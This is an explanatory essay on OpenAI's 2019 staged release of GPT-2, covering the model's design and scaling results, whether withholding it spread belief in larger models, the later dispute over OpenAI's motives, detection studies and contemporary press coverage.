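# GPT-2's staged release and the spread of belief in scale

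## GPT-2 and the claim that larger language models work better

On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that predicts how a text continues. OpenAI published a description of the model and a small version of it. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, and it released larger versions in steps until November. The decision drew wide attention to a model that differed from its predecessor mainly in size. It may also have spread the belief that larger models keep getting better, and done so more than the model alone would have. Judging whether it did requires knowing what GPT-2's results supported and which belief about size is at issue.

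### How GPT-2 worked

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and for each position the model gives a probability to every piece that might come next. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole text:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here each factor is the probability of one piece of text given all the pieces before it. To generate text, a program picks the next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

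A neural network calculates the probabilities using many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the real next piece more probable. The final values are called weights. Anyone who has them can run the model, so a laboratory can withhold a model by keeping its weights private. GPT-2's network is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer calculates, for every piece, how much to draw on each earlier piece. This helps the model predict a word that depends on something several sentences back.

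GPT-2 kept most of the design of GPT, OpenAI's model of the year before. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that they rearranged some steps inside the layers, doubled the length of text the network could take in at once, and made the network bigger. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data.

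Radford and colleagues wanted to train on web pages that somebody had found worth reading. They collected pages linked by users of the discussion site Reddit, and kept those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models on this text, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (OpenAI later corrected the counts to 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million.) The smallest was the same size as GPT, and the next was the same size as the largest version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. All four shared the same data and basic design, so they differed mainly in size.

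Most language systems of the time learned each task from labelled examples of it. Radford and colleagues instead tested their models zero-shot, on tasks they had not trained them for. To get a summary, for instance, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", used to introduce a summary) after a news article and let the model continue. They also counted a test as zero-shot when the prompt held a few worked examples, as it did for translation. The "TL;DR:" cue raised GPT-2's score on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries from 15.0 to 21.4, but three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

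Results on other tasks were similar. GPT-2 scored 55 on a reading-comprehension test, equalling or beating three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. People score about 89. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, compared with no more than 1% for the smallest model and 30 to 50% for systems that looked up documents. Radford and colleagues judged the zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

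### One test at four sizes

The effect of size is easiest to see on a test called LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, a woman tells a man with a cigarette that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. He nods, throws the cigarette away and takes the … camera. The word would be hard to guess from that last sentence alone. To make sure this was true of every passage, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and none of ten others guessed it from the final sentence, with three tries each. About one candidate in 25 met both conditions, which left 10,022 passages.

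None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues then tried got more than 1% right, partly because the researchers had begun by removing every passage to whose last word any of four simple language models gave even a slight chance. As they intended, the test was also hard because a program needs the earlier sentences to pass it.

Radford and colleagues reported two measures. Accuracy is the share of last words that the model gets right. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the right answers:

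perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th correct answer and N is the number of answers. If a model always spread its probability evenly over ten words, one of them correct, its perplexity would be 10. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect.

| | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 45.99% | 35.13 |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 15.60 |
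| 762 million | 60.12% | 10.87 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.24% | 8.63 |
| Best earlier results (two different systems) | 59.23% | 99.8 |
| People, by OpenAI's estimate | over 95% | about 1 to 2 |

Each larger model did better than the one before it on both LAMBADA measures. The same pattern holds across all ten columns of results in the paper's main table, with one exception. On common nouns in a test made from children's books, the largest model scored 93.30% and the next largest 93.45%.

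The second GPT-2 model is about three times as large as the first, and each later model is roughly double the size of the one before. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose by about six points per doubling in the first step, four in the second and three in the third. Radford and colleagues describe the improvement across tasks as log-linear, which would mean that every doubling adds about the same amount, but the gains on LAMBADA shrank. At three points per doubling, reaching the human score would take about ten more doublings, or a model about a thousand times larger. If the gains kept shrinking, accuracy might level off well below the human score. Four data points over a thirteenfold range of sizes are not enough to determine which would happen.

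There are also reasons to be careful with the 63.24%. Many of GPT-2's errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, so Radford and colleagues added a filter that ruled out very common words. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.66%. The previous record-holder had been restricted to words that appeared in the passage, so the claim to a new record compares two systems that had different kinds of help. The trend across the four sizes is more reliable, partly because it does not seem to come from memorised novels. When Radford and colleagues dropped every passage that overlapped with the training text, GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

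All four models' predictions were still improving when training stopped, so the table may understate what models of these sizes could do. Because the models all trained on the same text, their scores don't show the effect of training on more text.

In the same post in which it announced that it would withhold GPT-2's weights, OpenAI argued that tasks such as translation and question answering are part of general language modelling, so performance on them should rise further with more computation and data. It called this a hypothesis and added: "Others have published similar hypotheses." Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues had scaled up an older kind of language model in 2016. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had measured how the errors of several kinds of network fall as the network and its data grow. Radford and colleagues cited both papers. They described their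 own results as much noisier than Hestness's, but as a sign that similar trends continue past a billion parameters.

### Three beliefs about scale

Scale here means the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. People who "believe in scale" may believe different things. The modest claim is that larger language models do better than smaller ones. The investment claim is that the improvement continues reliably enough to justify spending ten or a hundred times more. The strong claim is that scale is the main route to general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work.

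The LAMBADA results are good evidence for the modest claim but weak evidence for the investment claim. A laboratory considering a model a hundred times larger has to bet that the curve will not flatten before then, an expensive bet if it is wrong. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders and a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, on how neural networks came to succeed. In Sutskever's account, the ideas already existed, and once there was enough data and computing power, what remained was conviction that the combination would work. He was talking about neural networks in general, but that conviction is also what separates the investment claim from the modest one.

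Gwern, for example, held one belief without the other. He followed GPT-2 closely and wrote poetry with it, but a year later he was still unpersuaded of the investment claim. The models that followed GPT-2 had led him to think that the returns to size were starting to fall off, and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, changed his mind.

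Gwern's version of the strong claim is that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the transformer, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. He contrasts this with what he calls the weak scaling hypothesis, that general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which researchers must find piece by piece, although each piece may be very large. He attributes this weaker view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. That is an outsider's reading of DeepMind in 2020, but it illustrates how a laboratory can buy a great deal of computing power without accepting the strong claim.

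The gap also appears among people who wrote about language models. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, lays out the case that GPT would lead to general intelligence, starting from the premise that prediction error will keep falling as developers add computation and data. The post's author doubts the conclusion, and thinks larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but that this would achieve little. The author allows that the models might one day serve as parts of some more general system.

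Each of these beliefs has to be detected differently. A newspaper reader can accept the modest claim and never act on it. Belief in the investment claim shows in budgets and in the size of the models that laboratories choose to train. Belief in the strong claim can probably be identified only when someone states it, since people who reject it may also spend heavily on large models. A headline about a powerful new model is therefore weak evidence that anybody adopted the investment claim, and even weaker evidence that anybody adopted the strong one.

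### Attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes a mechanism by which a decision to withhold something could spread an idea that was already public. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, and he distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all a capable team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already "known".

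Bostrom argues that a person looking for a way to do harm faces countless options and does not know which will work, so anything that makes one option stand out saves effort. Hiding an idea can draw particular attention to it, because someone who discovers that others are trying to hide it may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it than before. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thought the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

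Bostrom's categories fit GPT-2 fairly well. The weights are data, and OpenAI held them back. The discovery that a scaled-up transformer can write coherent paragraphs is an idea, and OpenAI published it. The hypothesis that more scale would bring more ability was already in the literature, so the announcement could do little more than draw attention to it. This mechanism doesn't require a malicious actor or that belief in scale be harmful, since a rival laboratory deciding what to work on next also has many options and limited time to search them.

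But Bostrom offers a classification and does not measure how common or how serious these effects are, and *Spycatcher* is one anecdote. It is also easy to confuse the effect of withholding the model with the effect of showing that it worked. Gwern quotes a passage about the atomic bomb in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener says that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already some 50% of the way there. Publishing a result has that effect whether or not anything is withheld. If GPT-2 influenced other laboratories because it proved that something was possible, then a full release in February 2019 would have influenced them too, and perhaps more, since outsiders could have tested the model themselves instead of relying on samples that OpenAI had chosen by hand. Only the additional attention that came from withholding the model counts as an effect of the release choice.

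*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, gives a little direct evidence that the announcement drew attention to an idea. OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. It believed that media coverage of the first release had prompted the discussion, which declined within three months, by the middle of May. This is roughly the pattern that Bostrom's account would predict, though it rests on OpenAI's own judgement of the cause. The interest was also brief, came from people who showed little technical understanding, and concerned misuse, so it does not show that anyone came to think differently about scale.

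### Telling the effects apart

Withholding the full GPT-2 model could have spread belief in scale only if people connected the alarm with the model's size. Someone who heard that OpenAI had built a machine for writing fake news learned about a danger, but possibly nothing about why the machine worked. Evidence that people made the connection would be in what journalists, researchers and executives wrote and said at the time.

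The timing of a laboratory's change of course also matters. A laboratory that was already building much larger models before February 2019 cannot have got the idea from OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. One that changed course after the middle of 2020 had better reasons to do so, because by then OpenAI had published formulas that predict a model's error from its scale, and had built GPT-3. Any effect of the withholding should therefore be clearest in the months between. But large training projects take time to plan, so a model that appeared in the summer of 2019 may reflect a decision made the previous year, and even a decision made after the announcement was not necessarily a response to it.

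The closest thing to an experiment is comparing GPT-2 with similar models that their makers released differently. If a model of comparable size and ability was released openly, without warnings, and as many people concluded from it that larger models work better, then withholding GPT-2 was not needed to spread that belief. If that model got little attention, the case that withholding GPT-2 had an effect is stronger. No such comparison is clean, because the models differ in quality, release date and the fame of their makers, and whichever came first had the advantage of surprise.

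None of these questions requires deciding whether OpenAI meant what it wrote. It gave misuse as its reason, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. The same post invited people who were excited about "cutting-edge language models" to apply for jobs, which a cynic could take as a sign that OpenAI wanted publicity. But Bostrom's warning about concealment applies fully to people who sincerely want to keep something quiet. The decision could have advertised scale to every competitor even if it was an honest attempt to limit harm, or changed nobody's opinion of scale even if it was purely a publicity stunt. OpenAI's motive bears on whether it deserves praise or blame, but the effect depended on what other people noticed and then did. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and it expected its strategy to limit how many organisations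 would do so at first.

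## OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, the two middle-sized models, the training text and the training code. It published the technical paper, the smallest model, code for generating text and some samples of the full model's output. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the full model would have had to collect millions of web pages, write a training program and pay for the computing.

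OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to impersonate others online and to write misleading news, spam, abusive posts and phishing messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that software would make it much cheaper. For example, OpenAI pointed out that it could train GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and then have the model write new ones with a chosen star rating.

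The evidence for these fears was thin. OpenAI reported that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit, and the model could do badly on technical subjects. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later thought that the company had named the right misuses but had not done enough experiments to support each warning. In a retrospective in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) gives impersonation as an example of a warning that OpenAI had not tested with an experiment.

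OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the work, so it hoped to gain time by withholding the model. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI was unsure before the announcement whether or how soon other laboratories would build similar systems, because laboratories usually keep unpublished research to themselves.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Biotechnologists and computer security researchers had long argued about when to publish work that others could misuse, and OpenAI thought that AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. On the day of the announcement, Clark and two colleagues, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, gave a long interview to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage said there that researchers had kept models and code private before. OpenAI's decision was new because it gave misuse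 as the reason and explained itself in public, to start a debate and establish a norm. Publicity was therefore part of the plan, since quietly withholding the model might have gained just as much time but would not have set an example.

### Who took part in the decision

Seven people signed the announcement. Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu were the technical paper's first two authors. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei was another research leader there. The others were Daniela Amodei, a manager, and Clark and Brundage from the policy team. Askell did not sign, although she defended the decision in the interview that day. Her name first appears on an update that OpenAI added in May.

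The policy team's role is better documented. 80,000 Hours introduced Clark as a former Bloomberg reporter, Brundage as a research scientist from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Askell as a research scientist with a doctorate in philosophy. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* credits Brundage with helping to devise the release strategy. Clark attributed the strategy partly to the 2016 American election. He said it had produced a government whose goals often conflicted with AI researchers' values, which made researchers think harder about who else might use their work.

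Much less is known about what the research leaders did. Dario Amodei and Sutskever signed the February announcement but neither the May update nor OpenAI's longer report on the release, while Radford and Wu signed all three. Solaiman and colleagues also list talks by Sutskever and Radford among OpenAI's public discussions of GPT-2 and its release. A signature suggests that someone was willing to support the decision publicly, but none of these documents records who first proposed withholding the model, whether anybody objected or who made the final decision. This evidence doesn't establish that the policy team persuaded reluctant researchers to withhold it, or that Amodei or Sutskever ordered it.

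In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". It quoted that sentence when it announced GPT-2, and added that its decision might be an early case of such concerns. Two months before the Charter, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had urged researchers to assess the risk of misuse before publishing and to consider sharing some work only with selected people. Three of the report's 26 authors, Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, were among the seven signatories of the GPT-2 announcement. It is therefore unlikely that OpenAI invented the concern to promote GPT-2.

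OpenAI also thanked eleven people for comments on drafts of the announcement. Greg Brockman and John Schulman had helped found OpenAI, Nick Cammarata worked there, and Tasha McCauley sat on its board. The other seven were outsiders. Allan Dafoe, Jeffrey Ding and Brian Tse worked on AI policy, Rebecca Crootof and Ryan Calo were law professors, and Kai-Fu Lee was an investor who had once run Google's business in China. Sam Bowman of New York University was the only academic specialist in language processing. Dafoe and Crootof had also co-written the report on malicious use. OpenAI did not publish the readers' comments, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that the outsiders approved.

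### From withholding to staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It gave no timetable for the larger models and did not commit to releasing them. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each step to study the effects.

By November, Solaiman and colleagues were describing the whole process as a staged release that OpenAI had adopted instead of publishing the full model in February. Some staff may have had that in mind from the start. But readers of the February announcement learned that OpenAI was withholding a model, and had no reason to expect to be able to download it before the end of the year.

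| 2019 | Model released | Published or shared at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of text samples from all four models, and a simple detector; private access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on the release, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
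| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI gave different reasons at each stage of the release. In May, it judged that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. In August, it reported speaking to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, though nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. OpenAI planned to release its own full-size model within a few months unless its partners' research or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model gave it a reason to stop. By November, other organisations had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that developers of later models would have one complete example of a staged release.

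The schedule bears on belief in scale because each stage released a larger model. Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI did not release all four models together because larger models tend to perform better, for instance by producing coherent text more reliably. OpenAI therefore took the modest claim for granted when it set the schedule. Anyone who followed the releases closely would have met that claim at each one, with the number of parameters serving as a rough measure of danger. The schedule gave no reason to accept the investment claim, since it covered only the four models that OpenAI already had.

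### What OpenAI learned about credibility

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article and let it write the rest. In August, OpenAI publicised their finding that 72% of one group of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles.

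OpenAI explained in a footnote that a person had generated the samples and chosen which ones readers saw, to imitate the way a disinformation operation might work. According to Solaiman and colleagues, each of three model sizes produced 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Their results differ somewhat from those in the August post. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the real articles. These percentages are a fair guide to what a propagandist with an editor could have done with GPT-2, but a much weaker guide to the effect of automated spam, which nobody reviews before it is sent.

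Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without hand-picking the samples. A script removed samples with obvious faults, such as stray advertisements, and readers rated the rest for clarity, accuracy and believability. On a combined ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

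The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second added only 0.19. OpenAI gave this small second gain as a reason for releasing the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public and the full one would add little to the risk. This is reasonable if the question is how much harm one more release could add, but it means that each release made the next one easier to justify, even if the total risk was growing.

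The November findings also fit poorly with the idea that the release process advertised scale. OpenAI had at first treated the largest model as too risky to publish alongside the smallest, but by November it was arguing that ordinary readers found the largest model's text hardly more credible than that of a model half its size. Somebody who read only those findings could have concluded that making models larger was no longer improving them much. But credibility is a narrow measure, and readers' ratings can level off while a model keeps improving at other things.

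### Detection and misuse

OpenAI also tried to build programs that could tell GPT-2's writing from text written by people. The May detector relied on how often words and pairs of words occurred, and it was less accurate on the output of larger models. On an even mix of real and synthetic text, where guessing would be right half the time, Solaiman and colleagues report an accuracy of 88% for the smallest model's output and 74% for the largest. Accuracy was higher when GPT-2 chose each word or word fragment from only its 40 most probable candidates, at 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

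For the November release, OpenAI trained a better detector on top of RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text rather than writing it. The detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful on its own. If 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are synthetic, and a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it catches 95 synthetic articles but also flags 495 genuine ones, so most of the articles it flags are genuine. A user could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 on a particular kind of text. In one test with Amazon reviews, this reduced a detection method's accuracy from about 83% to 85% down to 76%.

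People were not reliable detectors either. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Sebastian Gehrmann and others in which untrained readers identified synthetic text correctly 54% of the time. A tool that highlighted surprising words raised their accuracy to 72%.

OpenAI found little evidence that people were misusing GPT-2, and only a few explicit plans to do so on the public forums it monitored. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing it. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, and OpenAI thought these bots could be abused. Several governments had experimented with language models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of OpenAI's partners, showed that misuse was possible in principle. They trained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing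 (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and it produced propaganda that fitted each ideology.

OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. A state or a skilled criminal group would not plan its work on a public forum. More importantly, the full model was not available during those nine months, so the lack of misuse could mean either that the caution worked or that there had been little to be cautious about. The smaller models provide a better test because anyone could download them, and OpenAI still saw hardly any abuse. But they were weaker than the full model, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for less than three months.

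Later events support the view that OpenAI was early. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since occurred, mostly with much better systems, and had so far done less damage than he had expected. The company had imagined opponents with its own skills and money, but few existed. Abuse became common only once there were easy interfaces such as ChatGPT's. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

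### The dispute over OpenAI's motive

Nolan (2025) recalls in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that some critics suspected from the start that the warning was a publicity stunt, meant to make an unreleased model sound more powerful than it was. Clark remembers one common reaction as "weird marketing for a trinket". Others were offended that OpenAI, despite its name, had broken with the academic custom of publishing everything, or thought its staff too young and too sure of themselves.

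OpenAI wanted press coverage. It gave some journalists access to the model, and Clark described the approach openly in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that most lawn mower makers would not open a press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil, which was more or less what OpenAI had done. He knew that journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, so OpenAI offered them a way to write about those risks and someone to interview. He hoped this would lead to a better discussion.

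The main question is what the publicity was for. Clark was an interested party, but he gave his explanation on the day of the announcement, before there was any backlash. The Charter and the 2018 report show that several of the people involved already held these views. OpenAI then spent months negotiating legal agreements with universities, building detectors and monitoring forums. That much work suggests the decision was more than a publicity stunt, though some of it may have been a response to the criticism. Most likely, the concern was sincere and OpenAI deliberately used it to get attention, which also benefited the company.

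Clark's later accounts add that OpenAI was also worried about GPT-2's successors, a motive that matters more for the spread of belief in scale. In the 2024 retrospective, Clark writes that GPT-2 grew partly out of research that OpenAI had begun on what became its scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its scale. He writes that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors they could build by making it bigger. He had made a similar point while still at OpenAI, in Weights & Biases' podcast *Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, recorded during the Covid-19 pandemic. He said there that OpenAI had made a "classic error" by worrying more about later versions of the technology than about the one it had.

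If Clark is right, OpenAI withheld the model partly because it already believed in scale, before the decision could have spread that belief to anyone else. A laboratory that did not expect more capable successors to GPT-2 would have had much less reason to withhold it. An attentive competitor could therefore have read the caution as a sign of what OpenAI expected from larger models. The 2024 account was given after scaling had plainly succeeded, and hindsight may have sharpened it, but the podcast is closer to the events and supports the main point.

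OpenAI gave a different explanation in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company says it used to expect general intelligence to arrive suddenly, with AI systems remaining toys until one of them changed the world. Developers would have no nearly dangerous systems to learn from, so they could prepare only by practising on weak ones, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2. It now expects systems to become useful step by step, and so thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from how people use it.

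OpenAI seems to have revised this passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the old view led to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". The published wording is less critical of the people who made the decision, because it presents the caution as a source of lessons.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected publicly. As Nolan reports, he wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 rested on expecting general intelligence to arrive suddenly. He considered the staged release an early example of the approach OpenAI now recommended, because the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. His main worry was that OpenAI's post set a burden of proof that made concerns look alarmist unless somebody could show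 overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The record from 2019 supports Brundage on the question of sudden arrival. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of concerns about spam, fake news and impersonation, and its February announcement did not mention general intelligence. Brundage criticised the idea that AI would not matter until it suddenly mattered enormously, and said in the release-day interview that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". This was one participant's view, and some of his colleagues may have disagreed.

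OpenAI's account is stronger on the other half of its claim, that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. Clark said in the podcast that one goal had been to start dealing with the problem of releasing powerful models while mistakes were still tolerable. But this does not show that OpenAI believed in a sudden leap, because someone who expects gradual progress can also value practice. Brundage's version has a weakness too, because the plan to release GPT-2 in steps became public only in May.

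Each of them was also making an argument about the present. OpenAI was defending its habit of releasing products quickly, and Brundage was defending both his own work and the case for precaution. Clark, who was at the rival laboratory Anthropic by 2024, used GPT-2 to warn against basing strict regulation on confident forecasts. He thought the slow release had backfired by provoking people to copy the model. But when asked in the podcast whether he would withhold GPT-2 again, he said he would still release it in stages, but would study its biases and possible misuses first.

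### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase most often used about GPT-2, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in OpenAI's announcement or in its updates of May, August and November. In February the company wrote of "concerns about malicious applications". Askell came a little closer in an interview that day, saying that she and her colleagues did not "feel comfortable releasing the model", though this is still much weaker than calling it too dangerous.

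The phrase "too dangerous to release" appeared in a headline the day after OpenAI's announcement, when the British newspaper *The Independent* published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) on 15 February. The headline presents the phrase as the creators' own verdict, but other journalists were writing about GPT-2 at the same time, and it is not clear who coined it. The February announcement, which carries Dario Amodei's name, does not contain the phrase. He or a colleague may have used it when talking to a reporter, but there is no evidence of that in OpenAI's posts, so it should not be quoted as his words or the company's.

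*The Independent*'s headline presented a tentative experiment as a firm judgement. It also left out any mention of size, referring to an "AI text generator" where OpenAI had written of the risk from "large language models".

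## What the press reported and the public could try

OpenAI emailed selected journalists about GPT-2 before announcing it, on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time. Such embargoes are routine, and the technology site The Next Web attributed the rush of stories on 14 February to this one. In the email, OpenAI explained that it was withholding the weights because of "concerns about large language models", so journalists had the word "large" in front of them before they wrote their stories.

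*OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019) reported that OpenAI had given a number of publications, including The Verge, temporary access to GPT-2. MIT Technology Review, which published *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), also tested the model, as did VentureBeat. According to Futurism and BetaNews' *Fake news*, Wired and The Guardian tried it too, which makes at least five outlets.

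Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, objected to this on Twitter on 19 February. He wrote that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had, and he concluded that OpenAI had deliberately hyped the story. OpenAI had shown drafts of its announcement to a few outsiders, including the language specialist Sam Bowman, but they could comment on a draft without testing the model.

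Who got to test the model affected what the tests could show. A reporter who typed a prompt into the full model could see how fluent it was, but not how much of the fluency came from its size. A researcher with all four versions could have compared them on new tasks to check whether the pattern in OpenAI's results held up.

### What reports told readers about size

Five reports from 2019 give an idea of what a newspaper or magazine reader could have learned about scale. Two are the February articles in The Verge and MIT Technology Review. The third is Kahn's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (2019), written for Bloomberg and Fortune. The fourth, Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019), compared GPT-2 with software that fakes video and images. The fifth, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*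 (2019), covered the August release.

| Report | Headline | Size or data | Would larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent, 14 February | OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders | 8 million links and 40 gigabytes of text | Only a hint: OpenAI's next step is to add data |
| MIT Technology Review, 14 February | An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news | 45 million web pages | Not stated, though it credits recent progress to very large amounts of text |
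| Axios, 16 February | Text is the next horizon for deepfakes | "Enormous" data and computing power, without figures | Yes, according to Jack Clark of OpenAI |
| Kahn, 16 February | This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI | Neither | Not stated |
| MIT Technology Review, 29 August | OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI | Each released version as a share of the full model | Not stated |

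The five are hand-picked from the English-language press and leave out outlets with large audiences, such as The Guardian, the BBC and Wired. They can show that an idea was published, but not how often or what readers thought of it.

None of the five gives GPT-2's number of parameters, which was the main difference between it and its predecessor. Some journalists did print it. TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* (2019), for example, repeated OpenAI's figures of 1.5 billion parameters and 8 million web pages. But a reader who had never seen a parameter count would not have known whether 1.5 billion was a lot.

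The reports also gave conflicting impressions of the training data. MIT Technology Review's figure of 45 million is the number of links OpenAI started with, before it removed duplicates and cleaned up the text. Axios called the data and computing power enormous, and beyond the reach of many less wealthy research organisations. Vincent, in The Verge, called the same data "relatively compact", at just 40 gigabytes. Somebody who read only his report could have concluded that GPT-2 was impressive because it had needed so little data.

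Axios came closest to spreading belief in scale. Clark told its reporter that the program's writing would probably keep improving as developers added data and computing power, and suggested asking what such systems might be able to do in several years. This goes a little beyond the modest claim, because it is a forecast about models nobody had built. It falls well short of the investment claim, because Clark did not say how fast the writing would improve or what that would cost. The forecast was also a single sentence from OpenAI's own policy director, in an article about deception.

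David Luan, OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, told The Verge that the next step would be to feed GPT-2 more data, and that his team was interested to see what would happen and "maybe a little scared". Most readers probably noticed the fear, but the remark also revealed what OpenAI planned to do next, which a competitor would have found more useful than any of the warnings.

Other coverage predicted progress without explaining what would cause it. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if the technology matured, which he thought would take a year or two, people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. A reader would have learned that better fake text was coming soon, but not that a larger model was the likely way to get it. In June, Clark testified before the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing on deepfakes and other manipulated media. The hearing was about deception, as was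 the Axios story that introduced GPT-2 to its readers.

Kahn's article offered the least on the subject. Most of it is a sample that OpenAI supplied, a news story about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear material. GPT-2 wrote all but the first two sentences of the story. It reads smoothly, but it names the wrong Energy Secretary and places Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati. Kahn then reported in a single paragraph that OpenAI was keeping its most powerful versions private, but he did not explain what made them more powerful.

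The Next Web's commentary on the coverage made fun of the whole affair, but it stated the modest claim about size more plainly than any of the five news reports. It argued that text generators were nothing new and that OpenAI's only new accomplishment was having the resources to train a bigger model than anyone before. The bigger model wrote better text than the smaller one had. The commentary got some details wrong, such as the source of the training text.

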